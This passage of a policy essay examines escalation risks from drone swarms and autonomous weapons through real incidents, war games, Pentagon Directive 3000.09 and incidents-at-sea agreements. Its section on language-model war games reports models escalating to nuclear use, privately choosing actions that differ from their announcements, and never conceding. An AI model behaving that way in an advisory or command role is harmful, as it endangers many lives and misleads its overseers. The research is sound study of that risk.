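| Night of 7–8 May | Apparently sent drones against 15 places, but denied it | Fired at the drones |
| Morning of 8 May | Said that India had "lost the plot" | Attacked air-defence radars with drones and described this as a response of "the same intensity" |
| Night of 8–9 May | Apparently sent a similar or larger wave, but denied it | Attacked four air-defence sites with drones |
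| Night of 9–10 May | Fired ballistic missiles and larger drones, and later acknowledged it | Struck at least 11 sites, including air bases |

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, it is difficult to verify whether Pakistan sent drones before 10 May. The Stimson Center considers it likely that Pakistan did, because videos and debris show Indian air defences firing on both earlier nights.

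India thought it was answering one drone attack with another. But Pakistan had just denied attacking, so its public saw the Indian reply as new aggression. Some Pakistanis who believed India's version may also have thought that hitting Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities, was out of proportion to an attack on smaller Indian towns. Deniability, often considered an advantage of drones, probably made escalation harder to control in this case, because a government that denies an attack cannot easily tell its public that the enemy's response was proportionate.

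Using drones may also have delayed a larger attack. In BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025), the defence analyst Manoj Joshi calls using them in place of fighter jets or heavy missiles "a lower-level military option". But a senior Indian air force officer later said that after "relentless attacks" by drones, India's leaders decided to strike "where it would hurt". India's own drones had made this larger strike easier by attacking the radars that protected Pakistan's air bases.

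The fighting between India and Pakistan stopped on 10 May, after the American vice president called India's prime minister and the secretary of state spoke to Pakistan's army chief. The two countries' heads of military operations then agreed a ceasefire over an existing hotline. India had said it would stop if Pakistan did, and Pakistan could tell its public that it had hit back.

India reportedly used some Harpy drones, which arguably count as autonomous weapons. Pakistan said the Indian drone attack on 8 May killed a civilian, but there is no public evidence on whether a Harpy's software was responsible. There is also no evidence that drones on either side coordinated with each other.

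### Losing a drone and being hit by one

A government hit by a stray swarm is in a different position from the swarm's owner. The American cases of 2016 and 2019 offer little evidence about the government that is hit, because the United States owned the craft in both.

*Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 study by Woodhams and Borrie for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes research on how American military policymakers viewed hypothetical drone incidents. They considered losing an armed drone different from losing a crewed aircraft, but they were much less sure that they would treat a rival's drone in their own airspace differently from a crewed aircraft. Woodhams and Borrie conclude that the owner may see a drone flight as a small step while the other state sees it as a serious one. Researchers have since tested the same question in war games.

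One review of real incidents found that few states had responded to a drone incursion with anything more drastic than destroying or disrupting the drone, but most of those drones were unarmed. In December 2017, an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after a technical failure. China accused India of invading its airspace, and diplomats settled the matter.

Two months later, Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and then attacked Iranian forces in Syria that it believed had launched the drone. Israel lost an F-16 during the attack, apparently to a Syrian missile. Woodhams and Borrie call the air strikes a significant escalation of Israel's involvement in the Syrian war.

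Israel was already militarily involved in Syria, and India and Pakistan had exchanged fire before their drone attacks began. China and India were at peace when the stray drone crossed their border, as were Russia and Poland in 2025. In these cases, an incursion led to attacks on the other side's forces only where fighting had already begun. This fits Talmadge's finding that new weapons tend to accelerate existing pressures more than they create new ones, but a few cases chosen for their prominence cannot establish a rule.

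None of the drone incidents shows how a government at peace would respond if a rival's machine killed its citizens. The nearest comparison is from November 2022, when a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland did not retaliate, but Ukraine was a friend defending itself against a Russian attack. In the hypothetical strait crisis, a rival would have killed three of Southland's people.

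A crew's fate does not always decide the response either. The United States did not go to war when North Korea captured USS Pueblo in 1968. According to the Stimson Center, Washington agreed to an apology to free the crew and repudiated the apology at the same time. The evidence suggests that owners have more room to hold back when a craft has no crew, but it doesn't show that incidents with a crew would usually have led to war.

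### The incidents nobody hears about

Known crises are a biased sample of all incidents. Suppose 100 drones stray over borders, governments settle 90 cases quietly, and two of the ten public cases lead to air strikes. Anyone relying on news reports would put the rate of retaliation at one in five, when it is one in 50. Known cases can also understate the risk of escalation. If a stray drone contributes to a war, historians may treat it as part of the war's larger causes, and a list of drone incidents will then omit it.

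Governments also choose which missions to fly without a crew. The United States might not have sent a piloted aircraft where it sent the Global Hawk, so comparing losses of drones with losses of crews partly compares different missions. Some incidents recorded as malfunctions may also have been deliberate tests of an opponent's resolve, which the operator could have stopped at any time. Woodhams and Borrie consider such a ruse possible.

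These cases are a biased guide to swarms, mainly because people had usually limited the danger beforehand. If Iran's account is true, its officers chose not to shoot down the crewed P-8. China seized a survey drone with no one aboard, and whoever sent the decoys towards Poland, if it was deliberate, sent them without explosives. Each of these choices made it easier for the other side to respond with restraint. A malfunctioning swarm would not limit the danger in this way, and might hit the crewed aircraft first.

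## War games with human players and with AI models

No real incident shows how a government would respond if a rival's malfunctioning machine killed its sailors, but the organisers of a war game can simulate such an attack and observe how players respond. They give players a role, such as adviser to a president, describe a crisis and ask for decisions.

The design of a war game affects what researchers can learn from it. Two teams playing against each other can surprise one another, but no two games unfold in the same way. If teams respond to a fixed script instead, organisers can give several teams the same crisis with one detail changed and compare their answers, although no opponent is trying to outwit them.

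### RAND's conflict in East Asia

RAND used a game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) to study how AI and autonomous weapons could affect a conventional crisis. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had autonomous systems. A summary published by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives the moves:

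1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. The carrier was not very modern, so the attack had little effect.
2. American and Japanese warships exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their missile defences to work fully autonomously. China only watched.
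3. China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and used drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank as a result.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game.
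6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

The American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In this sequence, though, the role of misunderstanding is clearer than that of speed. The Americans could not work out what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have regarded uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-risk targets. The decision to sink the submarine came only after several rounds of provocation, so slower machines might have led to the same result. The machines were also imaginary, so their speed in the game depended on people's assumptions. A single game can show that such a sequence is conceivable, but not how often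 it would happen.

Before the game, Wong and her colleagues wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. For a while, something like that happened, but "the first time humans were killed, that really raised the temperature", Wong said. Attacks on machines had drawn crewed forces into the area, where they became targets.

RAND also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are physically exposed, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when machines decide and mostly people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. This is plausible, but China was also trying to change the existing order, so it might have escalated more whatever its mix of people and machines. Their caution also left the Americans and Japanese reacting to China's moves for much of the game. A government that expects this may let its machines make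 more of the decisions.

The hypothetical incident in the strait does not fit either arrangement neatly, because Northland's boats may decide to fire but the people at risk are Southland's.

Players in RAND's game put the commitment argument into practice by changing their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve. It is unclear whether the signal worked, because China did not respond to the autonomous missile defences around the Senkakus but might have been just as passive if sailors had controlled them. A real rival might not know that the setting had changed.

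RAND suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. In another set of games, some players chose a crewed B-2 bomber over an uncrewed equivalent because the crewed one showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams asked for both, the crewed bomber to signal resolve and the uncrewed one to signal capability. However, RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker security commitment. This is some evidence against the worry, based on Schelling's argument, that South Korea would feel abandoned if robots replaced American troops.

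### A malfunction in the Taiwan Strait

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has worked on a game about rules for encounters between uncrewed craft, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The institution also runs a game in which an AI weapon kills people during a crisis. Its *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* is the briefing for players, who advise the American president. In the scenario, the United States has promised Taiwan advanced missiles, China has held large exercises around the island, and an American carrier group is nearby. Boats of China's maritime militia, a civilian force that works with the Chinese navy, crowd a damaged American destroyer. The boats fire on a helicopter but hurt nobody.

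The carrier group's commander asks permission to switch on a new AI system that connects the defences of all the ships, distinguishes friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It can leave the final decision to a person or fire by itself. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes it 25–30% more effective in combat. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

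Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, studied how 107 national-security experts in 21 teams played this version. The organisers told some teams that the AI was highly accurate and others that it was less so, and also varied how well trained its crew was. After the teams gave their advice, the organisers told all of them that the president had used the weapon and that it had killed members of the Chinese militia. China then tried to escalate in some games and to preserve the status quo in others.

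China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended next. Crew training made no detectable difference to their earlier advice. Accuracy may have affected it, but the sample was too small to be sure. In the last event in the chain from a stray swarm to a wider war, the owner cannot or will not stop the exchange. The result for China's behaviour suggests that the owner's willingness to stop depends partly on how the injured state has just responded, so a restrained response could make the next step less dangerous too.

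In another version, participants play the Chinese side. In Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), a journalist describes playing this version in autumn 2025 as one of the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising President Xi Jinping. The Chinese fleet had a similar AI hub, which had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group of players kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became.

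In the script, the system then malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing several people. American politicians called for revenge, and President Trump was reportedly close to forming an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

The organisers scripted the malfunction, so the game can test how people react to one but not how likely one is. It also can't show that keeping a human in the loop fails to prevent accidents, because the players had chosen a setting in which the system needed their order to fire, and the script overrode that setting.

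The players' caution was reasonable. The game did not need to specify what 95% accuracy meant, but suppose that the hub misidentified one contact in 20 and that its errors were independent. After 14 contacts, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51

or slightly more than half. A person might catch some of these errors, though not reliably, as the Patriot accidents showed. The hub is not a swarm, but like a swarm's central planner it could pass one false label to every ship connected to it.

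The players' unanimous choice to keep human control supports Horowitz's view that leaders rarely want to give up control over escalation. But the players were American policy specialists, so their choice is weak evidence about Chinese generals. They also risked no real ships. A commander might find it much harder to turn down the extra combat effectiveness of full autonomy after the first sinking.

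In both versions, the players act for the country whose weapon malfunctioned. The organisers decide how the victims' government interprets the deaths, the step that real incidents leave most uncertain. The game is therefore more useful for studying whether a government would activate such a weapon and how it would try to limit the damage afterwards.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have retaliated the second time because the jet had a crew, or because it had now lost two aircraft to Turkey in two months.

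In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) separated these explanations by giving teams the same crisis and changing only the aircraft. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. Three learned that it was a similar crewed aircraft and that all four people on board had died. The 28 players had military experience, and each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander.

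| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Expressed a wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Feared unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

Concern about looking weak was common in both groups, so it does not explain why only the teams that had lost a crew wanted to attack. The teams that had lost a drone joked about it, and one agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to deter another attack, and proposed protests at the United Nations, fighter escorts and a show of force. One team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, so these teams might not have stayed restrained after a series of losses.

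With only seven teams, chance could have produced some of this pattern. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group one time in 35, or about 3%. This is fairly good evidence that the crew mattered, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. At 95% confidence, up to 53% of teams like these might recommend strikes after losing a drone, and as few as 37% might do so after losing a crew.

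A survey of 158 American military officers had a similar result. Lin-Greenberg asked them to choose a response to a comparable incident from five options, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even when the pilot survived and was captured or rescued.

In a further war game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they do not expect retaliation. This finding is close to Leys's prediction that uncrewed patrols will make incidents more frequent but less dangerous. But such incidents could still become dangerous, as they did in RAND's game, where the attacks on uncrewed aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

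These experiments are strong evidence about Northland's side of the strait incident. If Southland sinks some of the uncrewed boats, Northland's officers will probably favour a limited response. Southland, with three crew members dead, is closer to the position of the teams that lost a crew, all of which wanted to strike. But those teams knew that Katunia had attacked on purpose. Lin-Greenberg varied what the attacker destroyed but not whether a person or a faulty machine had made the attack, so we cannot tell from the results how much an apology and control logs would change the response.

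### Uncertainty about a rival's AI

In 2023, CSIS tested whether people respond differently when they do not know what a rival's AI can do. In the games described in *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 players with at least ten years of national-security experience made decisions for Green, a nuclear power with a treaty ally called Orange. Green's rival, Purple, also had nuclear weapons. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had some. Otherwise the groups had the same information.

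The players believed Purple was responding to them, but the organisers had fixed its moves in advance so that it escalated in each of three rounds. It began with a crisis over disputed waters. In the second round it fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's military advisers. By the third round it was attacking Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields, and threatening to use nuclear weapons.

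In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. Knowing what Purple's AI could do had no statistically significant effect on the kinds of response players chose or on how forceful they were. In the later rounds, this knowledge did not significantly affect which part of Purple's military network players wanted to attack or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The only significant difference was in the third round, when players who did not know what Purple's AI could do chose more aggressive conventional attacks. Some of them argued that a strong blow would end the crisis.

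The results don't show whether AI itself makes people escalate, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing that would require a group whose rival had none, a comparison CSIS lists among the improvements it would like to see. CSIS therefore goes too far in taking the results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory.

The sample was also too small to rule out large effects. If uncertainty about AI doubled the share of players choosing a harsh response, from 30% to 60%, a comparison of two groups of 15 would miss the difference more than half the time. The single positive result could also be due to chance. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and even if there were no real differences, six independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one "significant" result 26% of the time.

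Some players feared that if they attacked Purple's communications, its algorithms would have to rely on outdated information and would give worse advice. Similarly, if a swarm is designed to keep operating without its radio links, an attack on those links could leave it carrying out an order that its government had already cancelled. An opponent who does not know how the swarm is programmed cannot tell whether this will happen.

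Players in both groups wanted diplomats to talk to the other side, and those who lacked information about Purple's AI used diplomacy more. They also wanted more surveillance, although they worried that Purple's software might misread it as preparation for an attack. In a real crisis, trying to find out what a rival's swarm is doing could alarm the rival, particularly if surveillance aircraft have to fly close to the swarm.

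### What limits games as evidence

War games can provide evidence about how players interpret an attack and what they recommend, but researchers usually run few games, and players in a conference room may act differently from leaders in a crisis.

Games may exaggerate the danger of escalation. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timescales might make players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games push players towards action. Players may find it dull to spend a day-long game waiting for a diplomatic reply, although governments often wait in real crises.

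War games could also understate the risk of escalation. Players do not face the exhaustion, grief or angry parliament that leaders may face in a real war, and most have not just had colleagues killed. They may also try to look responsible in front of other experts. Nobody knows whether these influences are stronger than the temptation to act, and adding more players of the same kind would not answer the question.

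Most of the participants in these studies were also American or worked in American institutions. If a swarm strays, a Chinese, Russian or Iranian official with different experience of the United States may make the crucial judgement. In its report on Lin-Greenberg's work, Military Times asked how Chinese or Russian officers would respond to losing their own aircraft. When Americans play foreign leaders, their choices can show what Americans expect of those leaders. This helps researchers find mistaken assumptions, but it doesn't measure how foreign leaders would react.

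Rank also matters, because Lin-Greenberg's players represented military planners, whose recommendations a president can reject. In 2019, for example, Trump cancelled a strike on Iran that was already in preparation. Such a president might also have rejected the strikes that Lin-Greenberg's players planned. But military advice still limits what leaders consider, because a president with ten minutes to decide will usually choose from options that others have prepared.

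War games may be most useful for discovering possibilities that nobody had listed. Wong cites Schelling's remark that even very intelligent people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them. An analyst might easily imagine an AI that attacks too soon, but would be less likely to think of one that recommends a blockade so small that the enemy cannot understand it. Researchers can then test ideas from the game in a more controlled way.

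### Language models that make the decisions

Researchers have also replaced human players with language models. These studies are mainly relevant to AI that advises leaders or commands forces, so they apply to swarms only if a language model directs the swarm or recommends when to use it. A swarm that coordinates through simple rules does not reason about deterrence. Engineers have used language models to direct simulated drones, but planning a flight is a different task from deciding whether to fire on a foreign ship.

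Concern about machines escalating in war games is older than language models. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier US military experiments in which computer models replaced human players, which made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and this finding prompted much of the later work.

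Lamparth and colleagues ran the American version of Hoover's Taiwan game with their human experts and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model simulated whole teams of players and their conversations. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but GPT-3.5 differed significantly from the experts on eight of the 21 possible actions and GPT-4 on 13. GPT-3.5 was more inclined than the experts to let the AI weapon fire fully autonomously. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other, and describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

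The researchers ran games with and without a list of the president's three priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. When the models received the list, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 chose to hold fire less often. Protecting American lives came first on the list, and GPT-3.5 may have treated shooting as the way to do it. Both models are long out of date, but an operator who gives a swarm several goals in order of importance could get a similar surprise.

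In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament of 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

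GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. But if time pressure does make a model more likely to escalate, testing it in slow, open-ended crises could give a false impression of how it would behave when it had little time left.

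Payne also included accidents. With a small probability, the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that model knew about the accident, while its opponent saw what looked like a deliberate attack. This makes the tournament especially relevant to swarm weapons, because an unintended attack by a swarm could put two governments in the same position.

Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a wider campaign of nuclear strikes. The results were so extreme partly because the model had already escalated close to the top of the scale. The same small error during a diplomatic dispute might have produced only a harsher threat. Both accidents came on the last turn, so these games don't show whether the opponent would have accepted an explanation.

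Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models show how the models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suggest that the models escalate so often because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, much of which is about threats and resolve and little of which is about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data.

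League and Dawson offer another explanation. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, that had an old border dispute, and let the players set their own goals. The players made nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and made no demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

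This suggests that the goal can matter more than the weapons available. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. Their players could describe any move, whereas Payne's had to choose from a list. A list that includes nuclear strikes may make those strikes seem like normal options. League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered and propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario to find out.

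Running more games is much easier with language models than with human experts. But if a model tends to interpret every retreat as weakness, a thousand games will measure that tendency precisely without showing whether it is a mistake. To judge that, researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, such as human play or decisions in past crises. Almost no such evidence exists for nuclear war, and a model tested on a famous crisis may simply recall what happened. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board.

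The explanations also suggest different remedies for a swarm directed by a language model. If the goal is the main cause, commanders could reduce the danger by avoiding instructions such as "force the foreign ships out of the strait" and specifying when the swarm must withdraw. If the training data is the main cause, careful wording may not be enough, and the model may need different training or strict limits on the actions it can choose. Vox reports that some researchers got less escalatory advice by changing the models' instructions, which gives the first remedy some support. But these crises were simulated, and a commander would have to write the instruction before knowing what the other side would do.

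## Proposed limits and agreements, and the evidence that they work

Governments could break the chain of events from a stray swarm to a wider war at several points, including the commander's instructions. The risk from a single sortie is the product of the probabilities of each step in that chain, so halving any one of them halves the risk if the others stay the same. Technical limits on the weapon can keep a swarm from acting against its operator's intent, or reduce the harm when it does. Rules for encounters and shared information can help the other state recognise a mistake, and hotlines can help both governments stop fighting that has already begun.

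### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a detailed public example of technical limits. According to CSIS, the White House ordered a new version in June 2026, due within 90 days, with yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide.

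Under that text, a weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and use realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. The controls must make clear which actions are performed by the operator and which by the system. Such controls might have prevented the second Patriot accident.

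Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before units receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything else nearby. A substantial change to the software, mission, targets or expected countermeasures requires new approval. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander's decision to launch could be enough.

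Some of the exemptions matter for escalation. A weapon used to defend uncrewed vessels does not need senior approval if an operator supervises it and it selects only equipment as targets. Northland's boats might qualify if their software let them fire only in self-defence, even though the "equipment" could be a cutter with a crew. The two swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, each programmed to fire back at the other, might also qualify. The directive also does not cover unarmed craft, which can still alarm a neighbour, or mines, including the smart mines that US forces might lay during a blockade of Taiwan. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, which is most likely to arise in a crisis.

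Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and ambiguous key terms but counted the added design constraints and review requirements as improvements. CSIS argues that the directive should also cover the software that assigns targets to drones. That would make sense for a centrally controlled swarm, where one wrong label in the planning software reaches every drone.

The public has little evidence of how well the reviews work. Before the 2023 revision, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full process, as Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After it, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the updated process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a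 weapon or found a dangerous fault.

The order for a quick rewrite added to the uncertainty. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited the use of human judgment. Shanahan, a veteran of Pentagon policymaking, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly so quickly.

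### Which limits survive jamming

The directive lists jamming as a possible cause of failure. How jamming affects each limit depends on whether that limit needs a working link to the operator.

| Limit | What it depends on | When an enemy jams the operator's link |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each attack | The link | Nobody can approve an attack, so the swarm must hold fire |
| Recall, or an order to stop | The link | Fails |
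| Automatic stop after losing contact | Onboard software | Works, but lets the enemy stop the swarm by jamming it |
| Limit on area | An accurate position | Works unless the enemy also disrupts navigation |
| Limit on time | An onboard clock | Works |
| Limit on type of target | Sensors and recognition software | Works only if the software recognises targets correctly |
| Testing | Work before launch | Helps if the testers included jamming |

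Requiring human approval keeps a jammed swarm from attacking, but only if nobody has lifted the requirement in advance. Recall is less dependable. Swarms have little radio capacity for each craft, so an order to stop may arrive late even without jamming, and under jamming it may never arrive.

When jamming cuts off contact with the operator, the directive also requires a weapon to break off if it cannot finish its attack as intended, because the only alternative is to get further operator input. But the 2023 text has no general rule that a weapon must stop whenever it loses contact. A swarm can keep attacking in radio silence and still comply if its commander intends it to.

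A time limit is probably the most robust of these measures, because it also limits distance. A boat that travels at 10 metres per second and shuts down after 30 minutes cannot get more than 18 kilometres from its launch point under its own power, even if false navigation signals give it the wrong position. Northland could use such a limit to keep its boats away from Southland's coast, though not from a cutter that sailed towards them. However, an armed boat left drifting after shutdown is a hazard to shipping and may tempt others to seize it. China said it took the American underwater drone in 2016 because the drone was a danger to navigation.

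The evidence for these limits is indirect. The Patriot accidents support keeping a person able to intervene, and simulations can reveal some faults in a swarm's group behavior before launch. But there is no public record of how reliably an armed swarm stays within its limits while an enemy is jamming it. A shared fault in the software that enforces a limit could also disable that limit on every craft at once.

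### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement achieved

Even a well-designed limit reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it. Rules for encounters are meant to make behaviour easier to interpret. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after dangerous encounters between their warships and aircraft on the high seas. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks and provided for regular meetings where the two navies could discuss incidents. It relied heavily on existing collision-avoidance rules and established signals, so crews already knew much of what it required.

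*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by the retired US submarine officer Thomas Shugart for the Center for a New American Security, calls the agreement largely successful. The agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not eliminate them. In the 1980s Soviet warships still "shouldered" (deliberately pushed against) American ships.

This is the best evidence that rules for encounters can work, but it comes from comparing the years before and after the agreement. Relations between Washington and Moscow also improved in the early 1970s, which could have made captains more careful even without the agreement. But the agreement stayed in force when hostility returned in the 1980s, so its effect probably did not depend entirely on goodwill. It is not known whether any of the collisions it prevented would have led to fighting.

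The agreement protects uncrewed craft less than crewed ones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, writes that this behaviour would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But extending the rules to drones might not have prevented the collision because, as the CNAS report acknowledges, nothing stops a state from breaking such an agreement.

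China's record is also mixed. It agreed to rules for encounters at sea and in the air with the United States in 2014, but Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to American ones. China and India's agreements to reduce tension along their disputed border did not prevent deadly clashes from 2020 onwards, but they may have kept the death toll down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. If so, a rule that keeps swarms unarmed in disputed waters could reduce the harm from incidents even if it did not prevent them.

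### Shugart's proposals for the United States and China

The existing US-Chinese rules do not fully cover uncrewed craft. According to Shugart, the definitions in the 2014 memorandum appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Its guidance to commanders rules out shining lasers at the other side's personnel but does not cover blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Other maritime rules call for a lookout on duty at all times, which an uncrewed vessel cannot provide.

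Shugart suggests closing these gaps in stages. The United States, preferably with its allies, would first declare that its own uncrewed craft will follow the existing rules. It would then negotiate small amendments with China, and later a fuller agreement. That agreement could set radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, ban nuclear weapons on them, and define types of area where they would operate unarmed. It could also include a way to announce that a craft had "gone rogue" and that its owner no longer controlled it.

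The announcement could help Southland recognise a malfunction, but only if Northland would be less likely to make it after a deliberate attack. Suppose that Southland initially thinks an attack is as likely to be a malfunction as a deliberate act. It also believes that Northland would announce a loss of control after 90% of malfunctions and, as a cover story, after 30% of deliberate attacks. When the announcement arrives, the chance of a malfunction rises from 50% to

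(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

In a crisis, Southland might start out 80% sure that any attack was deliberate. The same announcement would then raise its estimate of the chance of a malfunction only from 20% to about 43%, so it would still think the attack was probably deliberate. If it expected Northland to lie every time, the announcement could even make a malfunction seem slightly less likely.

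A true announcement would be more credible if a false one carried a penalty. The two states could agree, for instance, that either may destroy any craft the other has declared rogue, so a government that lied would lose its weapons. In many cases the operator would also have to make the announcement, because a boat that mistakes a cutter for a warship has detected no fault to report.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a war game in which CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested Shugart's options. The scenario was set six years in the future. China had moved into waters and airspace that the Philippines also claimed, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support its ally. Both sides had large fleets of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft, some under remote control and some run by AI.

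The experts in the game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the new rules even if China rejected them, or accepted and then broke them. Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons. The United States would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway, so it would give up little. A public commitment would put pressure on Beijing. And there would be less confusion if only one side's machines behaved predictably than if neither side's did.

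The first and third reasons are persuasive without a war game. The game adds expert opinion, but it cannot measure how much the rules would reduce the risk. Shugart had drafted the options and convened the players, and one exercise cannot show what the same players would have done without the rules. Shugart also reports that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. Each government may want to use its drones to pressure the other without risking a crew, although RAND's game suggests that this can still lead to deaths.

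There is still little research on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, describes a workshop on these measures. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 for this work. One workshop participant believed that people had spent more hours thinking about the subject that day than in all the time before it.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

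Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about their deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

Much of the benefit of such a forum could come from regular contact before a crisis. If Northland had already told Southland about two malfunctions and withdrawn the software each time, its claim of a third would be easier to believe. Officers who had met regularly would also know whom to call.

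However, the information would be harder to share than it was in 1972. Sailors on both ships could see a collision and argue about who had turned too late, but much of the evidence about an autonomous attack may be in the owner's software, and explaining the fault could show a rival how to trigger it. Governments might agree to disclose only the time, the place, the general kind of failure and the correction made. That would protect their secrets but give the other side less to check. For now, the main support for the proposal is the record of the older agreement, which covered ships with people in command.

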